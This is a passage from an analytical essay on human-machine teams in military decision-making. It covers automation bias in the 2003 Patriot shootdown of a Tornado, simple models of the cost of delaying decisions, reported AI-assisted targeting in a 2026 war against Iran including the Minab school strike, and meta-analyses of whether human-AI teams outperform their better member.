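The Patriot air-defence system provides a clearer case of people following a machine's wrong advice. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base and killed both crew members. Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The soldiers checked for an electronic identification signal, received no reply and fired.

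The official British summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), describes how several failures combined:

- Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, when they should have been limited to the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado met them as it began its descent.
- The Tornado's identification system had a fault that its crew did not know about.
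- The battery had not loaded the codes for another identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers could not see the wider picture of aircraft around them.
- Their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

The soldiers had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

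This was an error of commission, but blaming the soldiers' psychology is misleading because they followed the rules of engagement and had little information with which to challenge the machine. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, also concludes that training and doctrine can create automation bias.

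The 20-second Lavender approvals that Layton described look like automation bias, but Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders accepted. If so, better-trained operators would not have prevented errors that their commanders had chosen to risk.

Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that, besides the Tornado, Patriot batteries shot down an American fighter, bringing the number of dead aircrew to three, and mistakenly tracked another, which bombed a radar in response. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the incidents and, according to SpaceNews, found that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. It also criticised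 the identification systems and the difficulty of combining Patriot's data with that of other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled why nobody had properly fixed it.

Giving operators a greater role would not have been enough to save the Tornado, because people were already involved in the decision and they launched the missile. To make a better choice, they needed information that Patriot lacked and the training to use it.

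### Why rare errors are harder to catch

When real threats are rare, even a very accurate system can raise more false alarms than correct warnings, as with the launchers among 10,000 vehicles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites the Defense Science Board's count of nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft flights in the first 30 days of the Iraq war. Suppose Patriot had recognised all nine attacks and mistaken only one flight in 1,000 for a missile. It would have raised nine correct alarms and 41 false ones. The crews could have learned, correctly, that the system was right about 99.9 per cent of aircraft, even though more than four out of five of its alarms were false.

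A system's accuracy also affects how carefully people check its output. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has checked 200 correct answers in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, and has had little practice at recognising mistakes.

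Some of this deference is reasonable. Suppose an officer is right 80 per cent of the time and the officer's errors are independent of the machine's. Suppose also that, whatever the machine's accuracy, the officer overrules it in half of the cases where only the officer is right and in a tenth of the cases where only the machine is right.

| Machine's accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Only the officer is right | Effect of the officer's overruling |
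|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 290 | 120 | 43 more right answers |
| 95% | 230 | 40 | 1 more right answer |
| 99% | 206 | 8 | 16 fewer right answers |

The officer's judgement is equally good in all three rows, but it improves a mediocre machine's decisions and worsens an excellent one's. With the 99 per cent machine, the officer catches four errors and introduces about 20. A commander would do better to follow that machine every time and accept its rare errors. A better machine's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes fewer of them, so the total number of mistakes can still fall.

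More checking doesn't necessarily stop people from following wrong advice. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a language model was right most of the time but not always. In one experiment, participants read the model's answers, researched the questions online, and became more confident in the answers, even when these were wrong. In another, reading the model's arguments for both possible answers helped participants when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. The participants lacked expert knowledge of the questions and used an older model, GPT-4, so officers checking a plan in their own field might do better.

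People are most likely to improve on a machine's answer when they have information the machine lacks, as in Meehl's example of the man with the broken leg. If a machine is right 99 per cent of the time, a general feeling that its answer looks odd is a poor reason to overrule it. A message that a friendly jet is returning along that route is a much better one. The British inquiry thought it likely that a wider picture of the airspace would have helped the Patriot crew to recognise the Tornado.

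## Time pressure and the cost of a second judgment

The last premise of the military argument is that a team can work out whose judgement to follow in the time available. The Patriot crew had about a minute to ask anyone else about the Tornado. A second judgement from an officer or a machine takes time, and a commander has to weigh that delay against how much the judgement improves the decision.

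### A model of delay

Suppose a commander decides correctly 80 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent of the time after consulting a second judge, which takes four minutes. An immediate right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Each minute of delay reduces the value of a right decision by 0.02, perhaps because the enemy column is getting closer to cover. Deciding alone is worth 0.80 on average and consulting is worth 0.90 × 0.92, or 0.828, so the commander should consult. If each minute reduces the value by 0.03 instead, consulting is worth 0.90 × 0.88, or 0.792, and the commander should decide alone.

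More generally, let p be the commander's accuracy alone, q the accuracy after consulting, c the share of value lost per minute and t the delay in minutes. Consulting is better when

q(1 − ct) > p, which is the same as ct < 1 − p/q

In the example, 1 − p/q is about 0.11, so waiting is worthwhile only if it loses less than 11 per cent of the decision's value, or 2.8 per cent a minute for four minutes. If consulting would raise the commander's accuracy only from 95 to 97 per cent, the limit falls to 2 per cent in total.

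Real decisions seldom lose value this steadily. A building does not move, so a commander who plans to strike one can often wait for hours without losing anything. A battery facing an incoming missile loses nothing by waiting until the last moment it can fire, but a decision made after that is worthless. Waiting can also help by letting new information arrive, as it probably would have for the Tornado.

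The model also treats a wrong decision as worth nothing, although it may do great harm. If a wrong decision does as much harm as a right one does good, then at 3 per cent a minute consulting is worth 0.792 − 0.10, or 0.692, and deciding alone is worth 0.80 − 0.20, or 0.60. Consulting would still be worth more at 5 per cent a minute.

### When the machine answers in seconds

Even when a machine answers in five seconds, somebody still has to read the answer and decide whether it is right, and a faster machine does not shorten the time that takes.

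The numbers in the table are invented. The machine is right 85 per cent of the time, an officer can check its answer briefly or thoroughly, and each minute causes a 3 per cent loss.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Value if errors do no harm | If an error does as much harm as a right decision does good | If it does twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone, at once | 80% | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
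| Machine's answer, unchecked | 85% | **0.848** | 0.698 | 0.548 |
| Machine's answer, one-minute check | 87% | 0.842 | **0.712** | 0.582 |
| Machine's answer, four-minute check | 90% | 0.790 | 0.690 | **0.590** |

Each column has a different best arrangement. An officer who considers only speed will stop checking, and on these numbers that is the correct choice if errors are harmless. The team is then exactly as accurate as the machine, however differently the officer thinks. As errors become more harmful, longer checks become worth the delay.

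The officer can save time by forming a judgement while the machine works and checking only when the two disagree. In the earlier vehicle example, where the errors were independent, they disagreed in 29 cases out of 100. If the officer spends four minutes on each of those and settles 22 correctly, the team is right 90 per cent of the time, the same as if the officer checked every case. But 71 of the 100 decisions are made without delay, so the average value is 0.68 + 0.22 × 0.88, or 0.874, which is higher than every figure in the table's first column of values.

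Checking only disagreements saves time, but it misses cases in which the human and the machine make the same mistake. It is safe only if such cases are rare.

Decisions also queue for checking. One person who needs four minutes per decision can check 15 an hour. Checking the thousand decisions an hour that army leaders hope for would take 67 people working without a break, more than three times as many as worked in the Scarlet Dragon cell.

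### Deadlines, stress and lack of sleep

The model assumes that a check is equally good whenever it takes place. A hurried, frightened or exhausted officer may check less well.

Charvi Rastogi and colleagues tested the effect of deadlines in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022). Online workers had between 10 and 25 seconds to predict whether a student would pass or fail a course after seeing an AI's prediction, which the researchers sometimes made wrong on purpose. Workers rejected the wrong predictions about half of the time when they had 10 seconds, and about two thirds of the time when they had 25. Fifteen seconds is a short delay for that much improvement, although predicting a student's result from a few facts is much simpler than checking a target.

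An officer who relies more on the machine under a deadline isn't necessarily biased. If hurrying makes the officer's judgement worse while the machine's stays the same, the officer should follow the machine more often.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, by Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey (2011), reports that people checked an automated aid more carefully when they were short of sleep than when they were rested. Participants supervised a simulated industrial process with a program that helped them find and fix faults, once by day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. The program helped them keep up their performance when tired, but they did worse on a second task they had to do at the same time, and were at greater risk of doing badly when they lost the program's help. Tired people may therefore be able to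 guard against a machine's errors for a while by neglecting something else.

Neither experiment used soldiers. *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (1991), by James Driskell and Eduardo Salas, did study US Navy personnel, and found that stress made them more receptive to what a partner told them. The partner was a person, so we can only guess whether the same holds for a machine. The finding is consistent with what happened on the cruiser Vincennes, where the air-defence adviser trusted a colleague's mistaken report without checking his own console. Kahn and colleagues' test of West Point cadets cannot isolate the effect of a deadline, because the rounds with less time were also harder. How experienced officers treat a machine's advice when they are tired, several nights into an operation, is still largely unknown.

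### The pace of the 2026 campaign against Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how fast targeting can now be. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's rate was about one target every 86 seconds, but the time spent considering each target could have been longer, because many people worked in parallel and could prepare targets in advance.

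AI contributed to this pace. Senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed during the campaign that his forces used AI tools to sift data "in seconds", and said people always made the final decision on targets (The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*).

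AI's share of the target selection is less clear. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, but a system can support a strike by suggesting the target or merely by displaying it on a map. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, did suggest targets, roughly 1,000 of them on the first day. Those reports also conflict with Michael's account of how the Pentagon draws up target lists.

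### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to a CNN story on the website of the California television station KEYT.

The American government has published little about the strike. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* in The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reports that Cooper testified the strike "correlated" with an American attack, but the United States has not formally accepted responsibility. According to the CNN story, the investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

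The most definite official finding came in September, when the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack". Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, adds that the mission thought the Americans had aimed at the school building rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base next door. They could have aimed at it while wrongly believing that it was still a military building. The mission is not a court, and its finding concerns legal responsibility and does not identify which person or program made the mistake.

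All further detail comes from reports about the unpublished American investigation, and these reports agree that the intelligence was old. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target because it had once belonged to an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base, according to Just Security. But satellite images showed that the school had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. In the delay model's terms, the analyst had already spent the time on a second judgement seven years earlier, but it never reached the people who chose the target.

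The reports differ more on the role of AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) says officials told Bloomberg that excessive reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. The article is a partisan summary, and its headline presents the officials' account as a Pentagon finding. With Maven's help, staff built and vetted target lists in minutes rather than hours. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it flagged nothing at Minab. If that is right, the staff made an error of omission. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding defects in it, and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault.

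CNN's sources described nearly the opposite failing. They said officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about it (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). Both accounts could be true of different people or programs. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* called the initial speculation about AI wrong, and Lawfare blamed a deeply flawed target-selection process, whether or not AI was part of it.

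EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says that Bloomberg reported Maven had recommended the school as a target. The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting does not include this claim, and quotes officials stressing that Maven does not select targets independently. On this evidence, the United States probably struck the school because of outdated intelligence, and some staff may have trusted software to catch errors it was not catching, but the evidence does not show that an AI chose the school.

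### Time or staff?

The Pentagon had removed many of the people who might have checked targets, so the speed of the campaign was probably not the only problem. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm in 2022 and ended it in 2025. The programme called for closer study of where civilians were before an attack. According to Erfan's summary, Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site.

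If ten people split 1,000 targets and worked for 24 hours without sleeping, they would have about 14 minutes to review each one. One person would have less than a minute and a half. Cutting the team reduced the time per target as much as a tenfold increase in strikes would have.

Waiting would also have done unusually little harm. The school had been in the same place for years, and checking a recent commercial satellite image would probably have taken minutes. An attacker who wants surprise has good reason to strike many targets at once, but can check most of them beforehand. However, Erfan reports that the order for such an extensive assault came only in the last days of February, which left staff far less time than in earlier wars. Lack of time may therefore have contributed, but the Pentagon had partly created that shortage and could have reduced it without slowing the attack itself.

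Since the strike, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. This provides a fast second check of the target file, but it will not help much if Maven relies on the same database as the analysts, because it cannot correct that database. Central Command has also added more open-source information, of the kind that could have shown the school's playground. This may matter more than the new software because open-source information can be right when the database is wrong.

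### The hearing in Washington

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a Ukrainian-led governance institute and the University of Massachusetts. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir. Its notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), describes a general discussion of accountability, civilian protection and human control, and does not mention Minab.

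*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told the commission that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. This is expert opinion, not a finding about Iran, but the delay model supports it. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target can stop an attack that looks obviously wrong, but can do little about one that looks right because the file is out of date.

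### Does the slower force lose?

The strongest claims for speed come from people who expect both sides to use machines. Lacey (2026) argues in *Humanity's Last Order* that AI will run military operations entirely, at least in the decisive early battles of wars after 2030. In Lacey's view, a force will lose if it keeps people "in the loop", where they must approve each action, or "on the loop", where they watch and can intervene. As evidence of what machines already add, Lacey writes that Maven made targeting five times faster and that Claude made it ten times faster again.

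Lacey's argument assumes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does every cognitive task at least as well as people do. Most of the conclusion follows from that assumption, because an officer's check could then seldom improve accuracy and even a short delay would be wasteful. But as long as officers still catch some errors that machines miss, a slower force loses only if the enemy can exploit the delay before the force benefits from its better decisions. The enemy can do that in missile defence, where seconds decide the outcome, but is much less likely to when the decision is where to cross a river in three days' time.

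The war with Iran is a poor test of Lacey's prediction because Iran had nothing comparable to Maven, but it shows that striking quickly is not enough to win. In July, Cooper reportedly told the White House that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who also testified at the September hearing, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. A slower campaign might still have gone worse.

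Feldstein also argued that operators have so little time to review targets that mistakes are inevitable. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, agrees that present forms of human oversight cannot work when targeting happens at machine speed, but wants governments to redesign oversight instead of giving it up. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser assesses whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser assesses whether the force should carry it out. A lawful strike may still anger a country whose support is needed for a peace settlement, and no fixed rule determines whether the strike is still worthwhile. A machine can help collect the facts for this judgement faster, but advisers still need time to disagree about it.

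Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, take a position between Lacey and Summers. They use the common description of command as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. When people carry out the whole cycle at their own pace, what they observed may be out of date by the time they act. Murray and colleagues would let machines observe, orient and carry out orders continuously within limits set by a commander, while a person still decides whether to use force. They consider it unacceptable to give up human accountability to gain speed.

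This reduces one kind of error, because decisions are less likely to rest on outdated observations. But a commander who enters only at the moment of decision sees the situation as the machine has presented it, and so is less likely to notice what it left out. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) recommends requiring a person to verify every lethal action. That rule has the same weakness unless the person also has separate information and time to use it.

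A force can use some of the time that software saves to check its targets, though both sides of the dispute tend to assume that it must use all of it to strike sooner. If software cuts the preparation of a target from two hours to five minutes, the headquarters can strike 115 minutes earlier, or check for 30 minutes and still strike 85 minutes earlier. According to Feldstein, armed forces currently use such systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent such harm, and so do not get them. Lewis thought it mattered most whether anyone checked the results afterwards, which does not delay the strike.

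### Deception and lost communications

An enemy can make a second judgement less useful by fooling both judges. Suppose decoys cut the commander's accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent, and the accuracy of the commander and second judge together from 90 to 74 per cent. Consulting the second judge still takes four minutes but now adds only four percentage points of accuracy instead of ten. If a correct decision loses 2 per cent of its initial value each minute, consulting has an expected value of 0.74 × 0.92, or 0.681, which is less than the 0.70 the commander would achieve alone. Before the decoys appeared, consulting was better than deciding alone, with an expected value of 0.90 × 0.92, or 0.828, compared with 0.80.

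Camouflage can easily hide targets from machines. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of all targets because they are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. The Maven figures may be out of date because developers keep improving the software. The data also do not show whether analysts and Maven failed on the same objects.

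Disrupted communications can delay a second judgement. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists narrow bandwidth, delays and unreliable signals among the conditions that distinguish military work with machines from civilian work. If jamming lengthens the wait for a second judgement from four minutes to eight, its value falls from 0.828 to 0.756 at a loss of 2 per cent a minute, and the commander does better to decide alone. The answer may also be worse, because the machine is working from old reports.

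If the link fails completely, the officer must work without the machine, perhaps after months of relying on it. Reichenbach and colleagues found this sudden return to manual work risky for sleep-deprived people, and an officer in a jammed headquarters may well be short of sleep. A machine that has lost contact with its sensors may also keep displaying the last known positions of enemy units as if they were current. Displaying the time of each report would let the officer see how old it is without waiting for advice.

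## Whether human-machine teams beat the better partner

To study human-machine teams, researchers have some people do a task alone and others do it with an AI, and sometimes they also run the AI by itself. If the four premises of the military argument hold, the team should beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Hundreds of experiments now bear on this, nearly all of them on civilian tasks.

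### What g measures

The experiments measure performance in different units, such as percentages, minutes and marks out of seven. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, has to convert them to one scale, usually Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical person's score lies from the average), plus a small correction for experiments with few participants.

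If officers working alone average 70 right answers out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and officers with a machine average 75, then g is 0.5. The average officer with a machine does better than about 69 per cent of officers without one, if the scores follow a bell curve. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. However, g does not measure practical importance. If nearly everybody scores between 97 and 99 per cent, a gain of a single point can produce a large g.

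### Better than people, worse than the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But only 171 of the effects came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, and in those the team did worse than the better of its two members (g = −0.35). On the invented scale above, teams would score about five points higher than people alone and about three and a half points lower than the better partner.

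*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is an earlier, similar analysis by the same researchers, covering mostly older kinds of AI. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation (team against people alone) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), 370 effects | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), 1,955 effects |
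| Synergy (team against the better partner) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), 370 effects | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), 171 effects |

The two analyses share almost no experiments, so the second is close to an independent replication of the first. The intervals for synergy overlap, so generative AI has not clearly made the shortfall worse, but it has not removed it either. More than nine in ten of the newer effects can't support any claim about synergy because the experiments didn't test the AI alone. A supplier who reports only that officers do better with its software can't support such a claim either, for the same reason.

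AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis. When a model from a different company rechecked samples of 30 papers, it agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions based on abstracts and 83 per cent of those based on full texts, and found no errors in the averages or sample sizes. Eight of the 54 experiments on synergy had unusually extreme results. Without them, the loss shrinks to −0.20, still clearly below zero. The figure for augmentation is a little less secure because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which take months to appear, so most of the models tested are probably older than those a headquarters would use today.

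A team can fall short of its better partner even when people could have corrected some of the AI's errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a test on 3,957 items from tasks relevant to AI safety. The AI alone was right on 65.3 per cent of them, and committees of unaided people were right on a further 12.7 per cent that the AI got wrong, so the best possible combined accuracy was 78 per cent. When people were shown the AI's help, they corrected fewer of its errors. Sending each item to whichever partner seemed more likely to get it right did not consistently raise accuracy.

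### Who is better alone

In the 2024 analysis, it mattered a great deal which partner was stronger. When people did better alone than the AI, the team usually beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI did better alone, the team fell short of it, with a g of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used an AI of the same accuracy for three tasks, including these two:

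| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the pattern would appear even if they were not. In more than 95 per cent of the systems analysed, the person made the final decision, and so started from a human answer. Suppose the two partners' errors are independent, and people switch to the AI's answer in 60 per cent of the cases where only the AI is right and in 30 per cent of the cases where only they are right. The team would then score 70 per cent on the hotel reviews, below the AI's 73, and 83 per cent on the birds, above the people's 81. The real teams scored 69 and 90, so these switching rates come close to the hotel result but explain only a small part of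 the gain on birds, where people do seem to have judged the advice better.

When an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, they may also stop correcting its errors, and synergy disappears. Campagner and colleagues found this pattern in seven sets of medical decisions and call it a "dominance trap".

People can also rely on a machine too little. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. In simulations, better-judged trust added only about 2.6 points more with a strong AI and almost nothing with a weak one.

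In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from the AI when it was the stronger partner. Together with the 2024 result, this suggests that as machines improve, officers will get more help from them and find it harder to add anything of their own.

### Tasks, division of labour and explanations

The 2024 analysis separated decision tasks, in which people chose among options or gave a number, from creation tasks, in which they produced something open-ended such as a text. The g for synergy was −0.27 for decisions and 0.19 for creation. The creation figure rests on only 34 effects and may be zero, but the difference between the two figures is statistically significant. Drafting courses of action is a creation task for a staff and choosing one is a decision task, so the machine may help more with the drafting.

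Dividing the work also looks promising. In the 2026 analysis, both augmentation and synergy were greater when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments of this kind:

- Physical therapists corrected an AI's analysis of a patient, and the AI then produced the assessment. It was right 93 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for the therapists alone and 87 per cent for the AI alone.
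- A model classified the images it was surer of than it expected a person to be, and passed on the rest. The team scored 84 per cent, against 67 for people and 75 for the AI.
- An AI drafted summaries and people edited them. The results earned 5.5 marks out of seven, but people writing alone earned 5.8.

Of the three cases, the summaries most resemble a staff editing a language model's draft plan, and they are the only case in which the team did worse than the better partner. The gains in the other two may also have little to do with cognitive diversity, because dividing the work does not require it.

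Results on explanations conflict. In the 2024 analysis, teams did about equally well whether or not the AI explained its answers, while the 2026 analysis links explanations to greater augmentation. All the 2026 comparisons of this sort are exploratory, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features separately and experiments that share one feature often share others. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) let people change the facts of a case and watch the AI's prediction change. People tended to find this more useful than a fixed explanation, but it did not make them more accurate.

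### Feedback, and why war gives so little

Explanations might help people only if they can find out whether the explanations were good. To examine this, Berger and colleagues went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and recorded which experiments had told participants the right answer after each case or group of cases. Only ten papers included such feedback. The typical participant judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback.

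| Experiments in which the AI explained its answers | Effects | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This may be because explanations give people something to check, and feedback helps them learn which explanations to believe. However, the positive figure comes from only four papers, its interval includes zero, and no experiment assigned feedback to some participants and not others. The experiments that gave feedback may therefore have differed from the rest in other ways. In three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow participants from case to case, people learned to side with a more accurate AI when they had informative signals to learn from.

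Combat provides few such signals. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly from late or noisy feedback, and a headquarters often gets both kinds. A strike on a suspected launcher may leave wreckage that nobody can reach to inspect. If the officer rejects the machine's warning, the vehicle drives away and the officer never learns whether the warning was right. Any record of results will therefore cover mainly the advice that officers accepted.

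There may also be too few cases to compare accuracy. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 100 cases with known answers to tell a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time from one that is right 80 per cent. A targeting cell could collect that many in an exercise, where the organisers know what every vehicle is, but no commander will plan 100 divisional river crossings in a career.

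### Talking to the machine

Most of the older experiments gave people advice they could accept or reject. A language model can also answer questions about its advice, which may work better. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two models. Alone, people were right 55.5 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 71 per cent and the much smaller Llama 3.1 only 39 per cent. GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points over working alone, and Llama raised it by 16, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people.

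People working with GPT-4o also beat GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the model failed by itself, so they cannot simply have copied its answers. This may be because a conversation gives the model several attempts, in which case the fair comparison would be with a model that also gets several attempts alone. Both models are old, and a current one would leave people less to add on questions like these.

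For contrast, Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people saw an AI's answer and its explanation but could not reply. These teams did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. They achieved 21 to 38 per cent of the gain possible from always following whichever partner was right.

Bansal's experiment also contributed to Berger and colleagues' positive figure for explanations with feedback. It originally found that teams beat both partners on three tasks. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as samples from a wider set, the result held for judging the tone of reviews but not for logical reasoning. Command is closer to the reasoning task, which is another reason for caution about the 0.30.

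Skill at working with a model correlated only moderately (0.34) with skill at working alone. People did better with the model when their messages took account of the model's knowledge and abilities. To find out which planners will work well with a language model, an army should therefore test them with one rather than assume that its best planners will also be best at this.

### From the laboratory to the headquarters

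Participants in these experiments had little in common with a divisional staff. In the 2024 analysis, 164 of the 370 effects came from crowdworkers, people paid small sums for short online tasks. Of the same 370 effects, 336 came from decision tasks, mostly with a known right answer. Every experiment took place in a laboratory or online, and none required participants to do anything else at the same time. An officer has years of training, may use the same machine for months, and has to run a battle while reading its advice.

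Some of these differences should help the officer. In the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did. An experienced officer is also more likely to be the stronger partner, and synergy usually appeared when the human was stronger than the AI. Fatigue, interruptions and poor feedback work against the officer, and nobody can confidently estimate the net effect.

The results for synergy in the 2024 analysis also varied widely, and sampling error explains only about 2 per cent of that variation. Based on the analysis's estimate of the spread, the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere between −2.4 and 1.9, a range from very large losses to very large gains. On decision tasks, teams were more accurate than the better partner in 140 of 315 comparisons (44 per cent). The average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular headquarters, but it is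 still a good reason not to assume synergy without testing for it.

### Is the better partner the right comparison?

Researchers can compare a team with its better partner only once the right answers are known. As *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out, the comparison therefore cannot help anyone decide whom to follow while a decision is still open. It is also slightly unfair to the team, because luck partly determines which partner scores higher. If a person and a machine were equally good and the experiment had 50 participants, a team of the same ability would on average get a g of about −0.06, which is far too small to explain −0.35.

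A commander may have good reason to use a human-machine team that never beats its better partner if they cannot tell in advance which partner that will be. Suppose, for example, that conditions may or may not resemble those in which the machine was trained.

| | Officer | Machine | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 80% | 90% | 87% |
| Unfamiliar conditions | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| Average, if one case in three is unfamiliar | 80% | 80% | 83% |

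The team does worse than the machine alone in familiar conditions and worse than the officer alone in unfamiliar ones. But if nobody can tell in advance which conditions apply, the commander has to use one arrangement for all cases, and the team has the best average when between about 17 and 58 per cent of cases are unfamiliar. Below that range the machine alone does better, and above it the officer alone does.

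Experiments support the idea that teams protect against the worse partner. In the 2024 analysis, teams outperformed the worse partner with a very large effect (g = 1.14). This is an easy test, though, because choosing between the two partners' answers at random would also beat the worse partner on average.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers fixed rules for combining two partners' stated probabilities into a single yes or no. It proves that any such rule does worse than the worse partner in some situations, unless it practically always follows the same partner. This holds even if both partners are well calibrated, meaning that the things they call 90 per cent likely turn out to be true 90 per cent of the time.

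| Vehicles | Officer's probability of a launcher | Machine's probability | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 90% | all launchers |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | no launchers |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | no launchers |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | both launchers |

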